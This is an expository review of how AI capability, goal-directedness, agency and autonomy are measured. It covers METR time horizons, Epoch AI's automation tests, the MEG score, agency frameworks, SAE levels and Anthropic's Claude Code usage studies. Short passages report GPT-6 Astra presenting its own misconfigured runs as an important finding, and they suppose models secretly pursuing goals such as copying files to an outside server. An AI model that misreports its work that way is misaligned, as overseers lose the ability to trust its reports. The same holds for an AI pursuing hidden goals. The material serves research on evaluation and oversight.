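The greatest difficulty is with work that has no answer key. METR added such tasks in November, including designing an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Its staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's work on evaluation design as borderline above its bar, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

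Fitting a logistic curve requires many tasks that a model either passes or fails, but METR has only a few tasks that test judgement, and people have to grade them. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Developers train models with automatic checks of whether an answer is right, and these checks are easiest to do in mathematics and programming. The skills that are easiest to measure are therefore also the easiest to train, so time horizons based on them will probably overstate progress in other skills.

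### Grading the work by hand

Epoch AI ran a more direct test by giving models its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The first round, in October, had 11 tasks. Human graders scored the models' work against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

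Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who submitted that report would have to redo it, even if the rest was good.

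In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index would have been very little help in choosing between them for this sort of work.

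The gap doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general. If the November round was about as small as the October one, three tasks on which the models differed by about 60 points could account for the whole gap. Every task also came from a single research group. Epoch AI drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping these tasks keeps the test useful, but the average then understates how much of Epoch AI's work models can do.

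Figures from the AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do. According to Faisal, OpenAI acknowledged in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original set. The investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate horizons at 80% success. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. Employees' requests are often vague and depend on knowledge of the company, so part of the difference may come from how people ask.

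### One general factor or several

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single capability score, as though one ability determined its results on every benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but newer models are usually better at almost everything. How much of the differences in scores a general factor explains therefore depends on which models we compare.

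As a rough illustration, suppose a model's skill in any particular subject typically differs from its general capability by 3 points. Among models spread evenly over 44 points, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, general capability explains about 95% of the variation in a subject. Among models spread over only 4 points, it explains about 13%, because general capability varies less while the models' particular strengths stay the same size. A single number can therefore summarize two years of progress very well and still be a poor guide to this month's leading models.

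Real differences between subjects are about that large. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering. Astra was still two points ahead of Fable overall. The six-point gap between Astra's two subject scores equals about five months of progress at the usual rate.

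Some differences between models also depend on who made them. Epoch AI found a second pattern in benchmark scores, besides general capability, and called it "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* cites this finding as one reason to give each model four abilities instead of one. The other reason is that the index places people on the same scale as AI systems. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty can be right for both.

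*Item Response Theory for NLP*, a 2024 EACL tutorial, lists the assumption of a single ability among the main limitations of classical IRT. But adding abilities nearly always makes a statistical model fit its own data better, even if they only capture noise. A fairer test is whether they improve predictions of scores left out of the fit, and Kearns and the ADeLe team judged their own methods this way.

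Even a strong general factor would not show that models have anything like human general intelligence. Scores could rise together because companies train their models on much of the same text, use similar methods, or add computing power that improves many skills at once. Model size apparently had this effect in the leaderboard that Kearns analysed. Epoch AI also points out that a specialised model can excel in its field and still score low on the index, because the score depends on performance across many benchmarks.

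## Measuring how far behaviour is directed at a goal

Capability tests don't measure how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a particular goal. A model with a high score may put little effort into a task, or use its abilities for a purpose that nobody gave it. Measuring goal-directedness first requires a way to tell whether a system has a goal at all.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considered how a person playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. She could trace the electricity through its circuits or study its program, but the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. Her best option was to assume that the computer was trying to win, and then work out its most sensible move. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. It also works for animals.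 If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain.

On this view, a thing has goals to the extent that treating it as having them lets us predict what it does, whether or not it is conscious. Giving it a goal has to add predictive power, or the stance would seem to work for everything. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which we could describe as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world. That goal adds no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern wouldn't move.

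*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) formalises the intentional stance by describing a system either as a device, which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which tries to maximise some quantity. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. This shows how likely the system is to be an agent, but not how strongly it pursues a goal.

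### From prediction to a score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how far a system's behaviour is directed at a goal. The method starts with a candidate goal and the choices open to the system, then works out how a system with that goal would behave at every level of success, from the worst possible to the best. Many patterns of behaviour can be equally successful, so the method uses the most random one at each level (the one with maximum entropy), which assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how well it does. It then finds which of these patterns best predicts the actual behaviour. The system's maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is how much better that prediction is than a uniform guess.

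Suppose a mouse faces three doors, with cheese behind the first. It picks the first door 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. A second mouse also picks the first door 80% of the time, but otherwise always picks the second. Both get the cheese equally often, so the goal of getting cheese predicts the same 80-10-10 pattern for both, and both score 0.460. Avoiding the third door doesn't raise the second mouse's score, because wanting cheese doesn't explain it.

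The smallest case is one choice between two doors, with the goal behind one of them. A prediction earns the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the door the system actually picked. A uniform guess gives each door a probability of 0.5 and always earns −0.693. If the system picks the goal door 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that door 80%, and on average it earns:

0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.500

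The score is the difference, 0.193.

| How often the system picks the goal door | Best prediction earns | Uniform guess earns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.500 | −0.693 | 0.193 |
| 90% | −0.325 | −0.693 | 0.368 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 |

The score is measured in nats, and one fair coin toss carries 0.693 nats of information. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal instead of acting at random. Over ten separate choices, the 80% system scores 1.93 nats, or odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the goal. A system that always picks the goal door scores 6.93 nats, or 1,024 to 1. Raising reliability from 80% to 100% adds more than twice as much to the score as raising it from 50% to 80%.

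The maximum score rises with the number of choices and options, so a score of 2 could be excellent in a small task and poor in a large one. A lectern has only one option, so its maximum is zero, which fits Dennett's verdict. But a working thermostat gets the maximum score for keeping a room at 20 degrees, since that goal predicts every switch it makes. The score doesn't measure how clever the system is or how far ahead it plans, and goal-directedness is only one of several ways in which agency varies.

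### Avoided goals and unknown goals

A system that picks the goal door only 20% of the time also scores 0.193, and one that never picks it scores 0.693. Giving these systems positive scores makes some sense, because a student who gets every answer wrong in a long true-or-false test almost certainly knows the answers. For those who dislike this result, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

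A minus sign still leaves the behaviour open to interpretation. A mouse that never opens the cheese door may be avoiding cheese, or it may want something behind the other door. With only two doors, both motives lead to the same choice. A third door with nothing behind it would help distinguish them, because a mouse that only wanted to avoid cheese would have no reason to prefer either of the other two doors.

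*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) draws a related distinction between bias and variance in a model's errors. If a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, the error is mostly bias, which could indicate that it is consistently pursuing the wrong objective. If its answers vary, the error is mostly variance, and the failures look more like industrial accidents. Only the consistent errors would raise a MEG score. In one artificial setting, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger.

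The goal is often unknown. For example, someone may suspect that a video recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in what way. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues search through a range of possible goals and report the highest score. With two doors there are only three possibilities: the system prefers one door, the other, or neither. In larger settings, they represent the goal with a neural network and adjust it step by step to better predict the behaviour. This search can miss the best goal, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

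The researchers tried both versions in CliffWorld, a small grid in which a simulated agent has to cross from one top corner to the other without falling off the cliff between them. Wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As the agent's moves became more random, both scores fell. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the official goal fell, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident. The score from the search stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better.

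The search must also be limited to certain goals, because otherwise it will find one for any system. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness by the text it produces. It is better to measure the text's effects, such as whether a file still exists afterwards. However, if the tester forgets to include the file among the effects measured, a model that is trying to delete it may appear to have no goal.

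Measuring goal-directedness does not always require considering goals about the more distant future. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week.

### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may try hard to find the cheese and still go the wrong way. MEG gives it a low score, because its behaviour looks nearly random. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for differences in ability. They ask how much of its ability a model uses when someone gives it a goal:

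goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skills would allow 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm. The model then scores 0.5. A model with poor measuring skills that builds the tallest towers those skills allow scores 1, even if another model builds taller ones.

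The difficult part is estimating what a model could do. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, but a model can measure as often as it likes and average the results. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations to estimate how tall its towers would be if it measured that well during the full task. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building them despite random disturbances, and doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

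They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o followed building instructions almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the design. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a perfect score.

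The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not come close to using its abilities fully.

A model with a low score may be pursuing goals other than the one in its instructions. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be doing so for those reasons. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They also checked whether the Gemini models did worse because a larger task involves more text. The models generally did better when guided through the same steps in one long conversation than when left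 to do the whole task, so the amount of text did not fully explain the worse results.

An online post about the study, *GDM paper*, objects that the test was already nearly saturated, since the best models scored over 95% and even GPT-4 scored over 70%. The method also works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts, so that performance on the parts predicts performance on the whole, and much office work doesn't divide this way.

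### Looking for the goal inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, separate ability from aim in a different way, by examining what a model seems to represent about its situation. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's openly available model, text maps showing the whole of a square grid between 7 and 15 cells wide. The model moved one cell at a time towards a goal. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that the model was following a habit such as usually turning right.

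In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it, though only about 3% of all moves were wrong. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A tester who considered only the official goal would have recorded the moves towards the key as ordinary mistakes.

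They also trained a probe, a small program for reading information from a model's internal activity. The probe classified each cell of the grid as a wall, the goal, the model itself or empty, and was right about 70 to 76% of the time. The resulting maps showed walls only vaguely, but on average they placed the model and the goal less than two cells from their true positions.

The model's moves were best moves on its decoded map 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, so many of the model's mistakes may have come from pursuing its goal with an inaccurate map.

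Some of the 57.9% is probably coincidence. In open spaces, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move can easily fit a wrong map by chance. The figure was 88.4% in nearly open grids and 37.4% in the densest mazes. The real grid also predicted about 87% of the model's moves overall, more than the decoded map did.

It isn't clear that the model used the map the probe found. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity in single layers at the points where the probe had read it, and the moves did not change. Their changes had an effect only when they altered all layers at once, and only at other points in the text. The study therefore supports the idea that a model can pursue a goal with a faulty picture of its surroundings, but doesn't establish that the faulty picture caused the errors.

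### The objection that no such measure is objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One reason is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to stop other mice from getting it. In an ordinary maze, all these goals would lead to the same moves. If the maze contains no cheese, no way of moving is better than any other for getting it, so the MEG score is zero whether or not the mouse likes cheese.

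They also object that MEG treats everything except the system as a fixed background. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to consider what the other will do. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or just can't smell the cheese. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem because AI agents increasingly deal with people and with each other, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

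Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside a system will settle the matter either. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then had another program guess from each network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can do the same job in so many different ways that a goal leaves no common trace, though they acknowledge that the fault may lie with the guessing program. Their result is also compatible with the maze study, which read the changing activity of one model instead of comparing the settings of separately trained networks.

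*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument. It starts from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. It argues that each of these conditions depends on a choice by the observer. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of either the person or the surroundings. For an AI agent, someone has to decide whether the boundary includes only the model or also the harness that stores its notes.

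Whether a system counts as having a goal depends on a similar choice. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the heating to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. To rule these out, we need a principle about which goals are meaningful. Abel and colleagues call the full set of choices a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

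### What a relative measure can still show

Dennett answered a similar worry in 1981. He wrote that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective". Similarly, two people who agree on the doors, the goal and how often the system picks each door will calculate the same MEG, 0.193, whatever they think about the minds of mice. Dennett also accepted that two interpretations of the same person might predict equally well, and that both would then describe real patterns.

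The critics accept much of this. Rajcic and Søgaard agree that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose between frames. This criterion would rule out attributing goals to rocks and lecterns, for the reason Dennett gave.

The problem of telling specific goals from general ones is also less serious than it seems. Replacing the cheese with bread shows whether a mouse wants cheese in particular or any food. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but they don't all matter in practice, since someone baiting a mousetrap doesn't need to know whether the mouse would prefer a different brand.

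So the reply shows that a relative measure need not be a mere matter of opinion, but it is less successful at showing that this measure is as useful as other relative quantities. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert a speed measured from a moving train into one measured from the platform. No general rule converts a MEG score for one goal and set of choices into a score for another. Two studies that use different goals or sets of choices may therefore be impossible to compare, even if both are correct.

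A stated frame is also least helpful to someone looking for a goal that nobody intended. A high score for copying files to an outside server would be worth investigating, whether or not the goal turned out to be harmful. A low score could mean that the system has no such goal, that the test gave it no opportunity to pursue one, or that the tester measured the wrong thing. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not show that it is absent.

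A high score applies only to the situations in the test. A mouse that has learned to look for yellow things will get a perfect score for pursuing cheese if cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, but a lower score if there is also a lemon. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's situation could show which goals still predict its behaviour, but their measure does not yet include such changes.

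## Profiles of agency and levels of autonomy

Agents differ in many ways besides how strongly they pursue a goal, and several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to list them. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton propose seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, so each agent is a point in a seven-dimensional space.

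### A sponge larva, a vacuum cleaner and a coding agent

The first capacity is representation, which means detecting and tracking the surroundings, one's own state and one's possible actions. Goal-directedness means having goals and spending energy or thought on them. Expectation combines these two, since it means estimating the value of each possible behaviour. Decision-making is choosing and starting a behaviour. Planning and self-monitoring extend this to sequences of actions over time. Learning means noticing when an outcome differs from what was expected and revising one's expectations. The seventh capacity, autonomy, is exercising the other six without outside control.

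Chai and Railton's example of a low profile of agency is a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable place on a reef to attach itself. A "smart" robot vacuum cleaner is another example. It learns a map of the room by wandering around, sets off now and then to check for dust, and turns itself on or off as the dust level changes. The larva is an agent because it uses information and energy to get something done, unlike a grain of sand, which might follow the same path in a current.

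The table below gives rough ratings for both of them on every capacity, which the paper does not do. It also includes a present-day coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which reads and edits a user's files and runs commands.

| Capacity | Sponge larva | Robot vacuum cleaner | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Light, nearby threats | Map of the room, dust | Files, test results, the user's requests |
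| Goal-directedness | Finding a place to settle | A clean floor | Whatever task the user sets |
| Expectation | Little, if any | Little | Predicts what a change to the program will do |
| Decision-making | Simple responses | When to start and stop | Which file to change, which command to run |
| Planning | None | Little | Long sequences of steps |
| Learning | Little | The map | From errors during a task, but little afterwards unless it keeps notes |
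| Autonomy | High | High | Depends on its permission settings |

The coding agent is ahead of the larva on most rows but not on autonomy, because it sometimes has to wait for approval and the larva never does. The agent's goals also come from outside. Chai and Railton point out that people still set most of the final goals of AI agents, which can choose only plans and intermediate goals. Humans and other animals also change their final goals.

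The seven capacities depend on each other. A system can't estimate the value of a behaviour it doesn't represent, and it can't learn from surprises if it expects nothing. Some combinations of scores are therefore impossible, and a high score on one capacity often implies something about the others.

### Two shorter lists

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but score high on the other four dimensions. Intentionality is acting for reasons. Dung argues that this requires beliefs and probably the ability to reflect on one's reasons and reject them. All living things have at least a little goal-directedness, but perhaps only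 humans and some intelligent animals have intentionality.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents by four properties meant to help regulators: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It rates four systems from 0 to 5 on each.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
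| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car scores higher than AlphaGo on all four dimensions, so it has more agency however they are weighted. But compared with Claude, it scores higher on autonomy and efficacy, the same on goal complexity and lower on generality. Dung concludes from cases like this that it doesn't always make sense to ask which of two systems has more agency.

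Efficacy ratings depend on both how much a system can change and where it acts. A system with limited effects in the physical world gets a 3, the same as one with intermediate effects that depend on people carrying out its suggestions. Assigning a rating takes some judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit AlphaGo with complete mastery of Go but give it a 1, because it can't change the rules. Someone who judged efficacy by control over the game's outcome could use the same scheme to give it a 3.

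All three lists include autonomy and the pursuit of goals, but each leaves out something important. Chai and Railton have no dimension for efficacy, so a chatbot that gains access to a bank account could stay at nearly the same point in their space. Dung has no dimension for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't consider how a system represents its surroundings or whether it learns, and they deliberately don't require mental states like ours. These choices make it easier to rate a system from the outside, but a system that follows fixed rules and one that learned its behaviour can have the same profile.

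The lists also differ in what they call "autonomy", though not in how they describe ChatGPT's behavior. Dung says a system must start acting by itself to have even minimal autonomy, and ChatGPT doesn't qualify because it waits for a prompt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for autonomy because it works out its own answers once prompted.

### Which dimensions have tests

The September survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects the ways researchers measure five aspects of agency: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (keeping memory and intentions consistent over time).

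The best-established tests measure interaction with the environment. A standard navigation score is the shortest possible distance divided by the distance the agent travelled, or zero if the agent fails to reach its destination. If the shortest route is 10 metres, a robot that takes it scores 1 and one that wanders for 20 metres before arriving scores 0.5. Tool-use benchmarks check whether an agent called the right tool with the right details, and others test whether it resists attackers who try to insert their own instructions.

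A measure can have a formula and still be misleading. For example, one measure of robustness divides an agent's accuracy when its tools break down by its normal accuracy. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, while a nearly useless agent that gets 10% either way scores a perfect 1. The score therefore means little without the agent's normal accuracy.

Generality, goal complexity and intentionality are mostly rated with rubrics, which describe each level in words and rely on a judge to choose one. A rubric for foresight, for example, distinguishes a system that predicts "only trivial or surface-level consequences" from one that identifies the direct outcomes of its actions. Two judges could easily disagree about which description fits. Lassiter and Bent object that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of generality depend on how many tasks an agent has mastered, without defining mastery.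 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that measurement needs more work, and suggest using the length of the tasks a system can complete, which METR's time horizon measures, as a proxy for goal complexity.

The survey lists formulas for temporal coherence that track how far a system's internal state has drifted from a reference state. Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's internal state, and Lassiter and Bent still call for benchmarks of memory and awareness of the current state. There are several rubrics for autonomy and one simple measure, the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in. That share depends on the supervisor as well as the agent, since an inattentive supervisor will rarely step in.

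The strongest tests therefore measure how competently an agent acts. They show much less about whether it would act without being told to or how it would choose its goals.

In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) tried to fill part of this gap by scoring six systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, both in use and while idle. Claude Code averaged 2.29 in use and 0.57 while idle. These scores deserve little weight because Presgraves was the only rater, judged five of the systems mainly from public documents, and built the sixth, which ranked first. Still, the idle test rests on a useful idea, which is to remove every prompt, schedule and outside event and see whether the system does anything.

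### From undersea machines to self-driving cars

Engineers had a practical reason to measure autonomy long before AI agents existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles and robot arms that people operate from a distance. Fully autonomous machines weren't available, so they asked how much of the work to give a computer while a person kept control of the planning. They proposed a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Further up, the computer suggests options, then acts if the person approves, then acts unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

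Sheridan, one of the ladder's inventors, later worked with Parasuraman and Wickens on *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), which separates four jobs that a computer can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each job can have its own level, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of a single place on the ladder. An underwater vehicle might find objects on the seabed by itself but leave a person to decide which ones to pick up.

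Middle levels of automation are meant partly to keep operators involved, so that they understand the situation better and have less trouble when they need to act. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 experiment, gives this as a reason researchers had become interested in them.

The best-known scale of autonomy is the one for cars from SAE International, an engineering association. It has six levels, from 0 for no automation to 5 for a car that can drive itself everywhere. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 it does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver in the conditions it was built for. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4 as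 the most important change in that year's revision. The distinction matters because a driver at level 3 has to stay awake in case they need to take over.

A car's SAE level shows what the person in the car has to do, which is what passengers, insurers and courts most need to know. A higher level doesn't mean a more capable car. A driverless shuttle that only goes up and down one quiet street is at level 4, while a car that can handle almost any road but needs its driver to watch is at level 2.

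### One agent at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the same idea to software, defining five levels of autonomy by the user's role. Its example is an agent with the same model, tools and computer at every level, whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
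|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the work. The user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice. The user can request changes but can't take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a decision confirmed. |
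| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can only watch or switch it off. |

*Levels of AGI* uses similar names for its autonomy levels, but they describe the AI's role rather than the user's. At its level 2, the AI is a "consultant" that helps only when someone asks. At Feng and colleagues' level 3, the user is the consultant and the agent is in charge. A company that reports its product as "consultant level" could mean either level.

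Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities. Suppose a coding agent needs ten actions to fix a program that crashes on empty files. Its developers could require it to ask before each action or let it take all ten without asking.

If the user approves all ten actions, the agent makes the same repair under both settings, using the same model, tools and skills. But if she goes to lunch after approving the third action, the first setting leaves her with an unfinished repair and the second with a working program. The second setting gives the agent more permission but no more capacity. It would give an incompetent agent the same permission, and that agent could make all its mistakes while she was away.

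Taking away an agent's tool is different from requiring the agent to get approval. An agent that can no longer run programs can't test its repair, however much the user trusts it. Feng and colleagues describe tools as a matter of agency and approval as a matter of autonomy. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it processes thousands of sums in the background with nobody watching.

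One proposal for measuring autonomy is to run an agent on a set of tasks without any help. If it scores below a required level, a user gives it approvals, then advice, then more active help, until it passes. For example, if the required score is 80% and the agent gets 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice, it is at autonomy level 3 because it needs advice to pass.

This procedure doesn't fully separate an agent's permissions from its capacity. An agent designed to work alone will not reach level 5 if it usually fails, even if it never asks for help. A better model could raise an agent's level without any change in its permissions. The test measures how much help an agent needs to do well. A company that wants to know how much freedom it has given an agent can find this in the agent's settings.

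### What people let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people used Claude Code. It timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. These long turns then became somewhat shorter, perhaps because many new users had joined and others had returned to work after the holidays.

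Duration rose steadily and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. Duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy, though, because a faster model finishes the same work in less time.

By default, Claude Code asks users to approve its actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

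That is plausible, but there are other possible reasons. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and a long turn gives them more time to interrupt. People who use a product 750 times may also have been different from other users from the start.

The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

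Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its best evidence comes from its own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also mentions Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours, but acknowledges that this is not comparable with the length of a turn.

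Anthropic also advises governments not to require approval for every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in fewer interruptions. Still, Feng and colleagues raise a similar concern about level 4, where users may start to approve every request without reading it.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user request led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about five for novices and 12 for experts. "Expert" means someone who knows the subject of the task well, not someone with long experience of Claude Code. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules an accounting program must follow.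 Claude rated users' expertise from the transcripts, and produced many of the other measures in both studies the same way.

These figures leave out sessions that run without a user, which make up a substantial share of the total. They also predate the models released in the second half of 2026, so agents may now work for much longer.

### When a single ladder misleads

In a typical session in the June study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent therefore had little autonomy in planning and a lot in execution, and a single level between the two would misdescribe both. Parasuraman and colleagues assign separate levels to separate functions, which fits this pattern better.

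Autonomy and risk don't always rise together, because an agent with little autonomy can still do a lot of damage if it handles something dangerous. In the February study, Claude rated samples of agents' actions from 1 to 10 on both. Routine checks that a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of sodium metal and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Anthropic treats these ratings as rough comparisons, and some of the actions may have been simulated, but the point doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

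The 2026 *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, written for companies that build their own agents, adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. This approach is reasonable when the agents do similar work with similar tools, but a company whose agents do different work also needs to know what each one can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing an agent for each deployment, because new tools or a new setting can change its profile even if the model stays the same.

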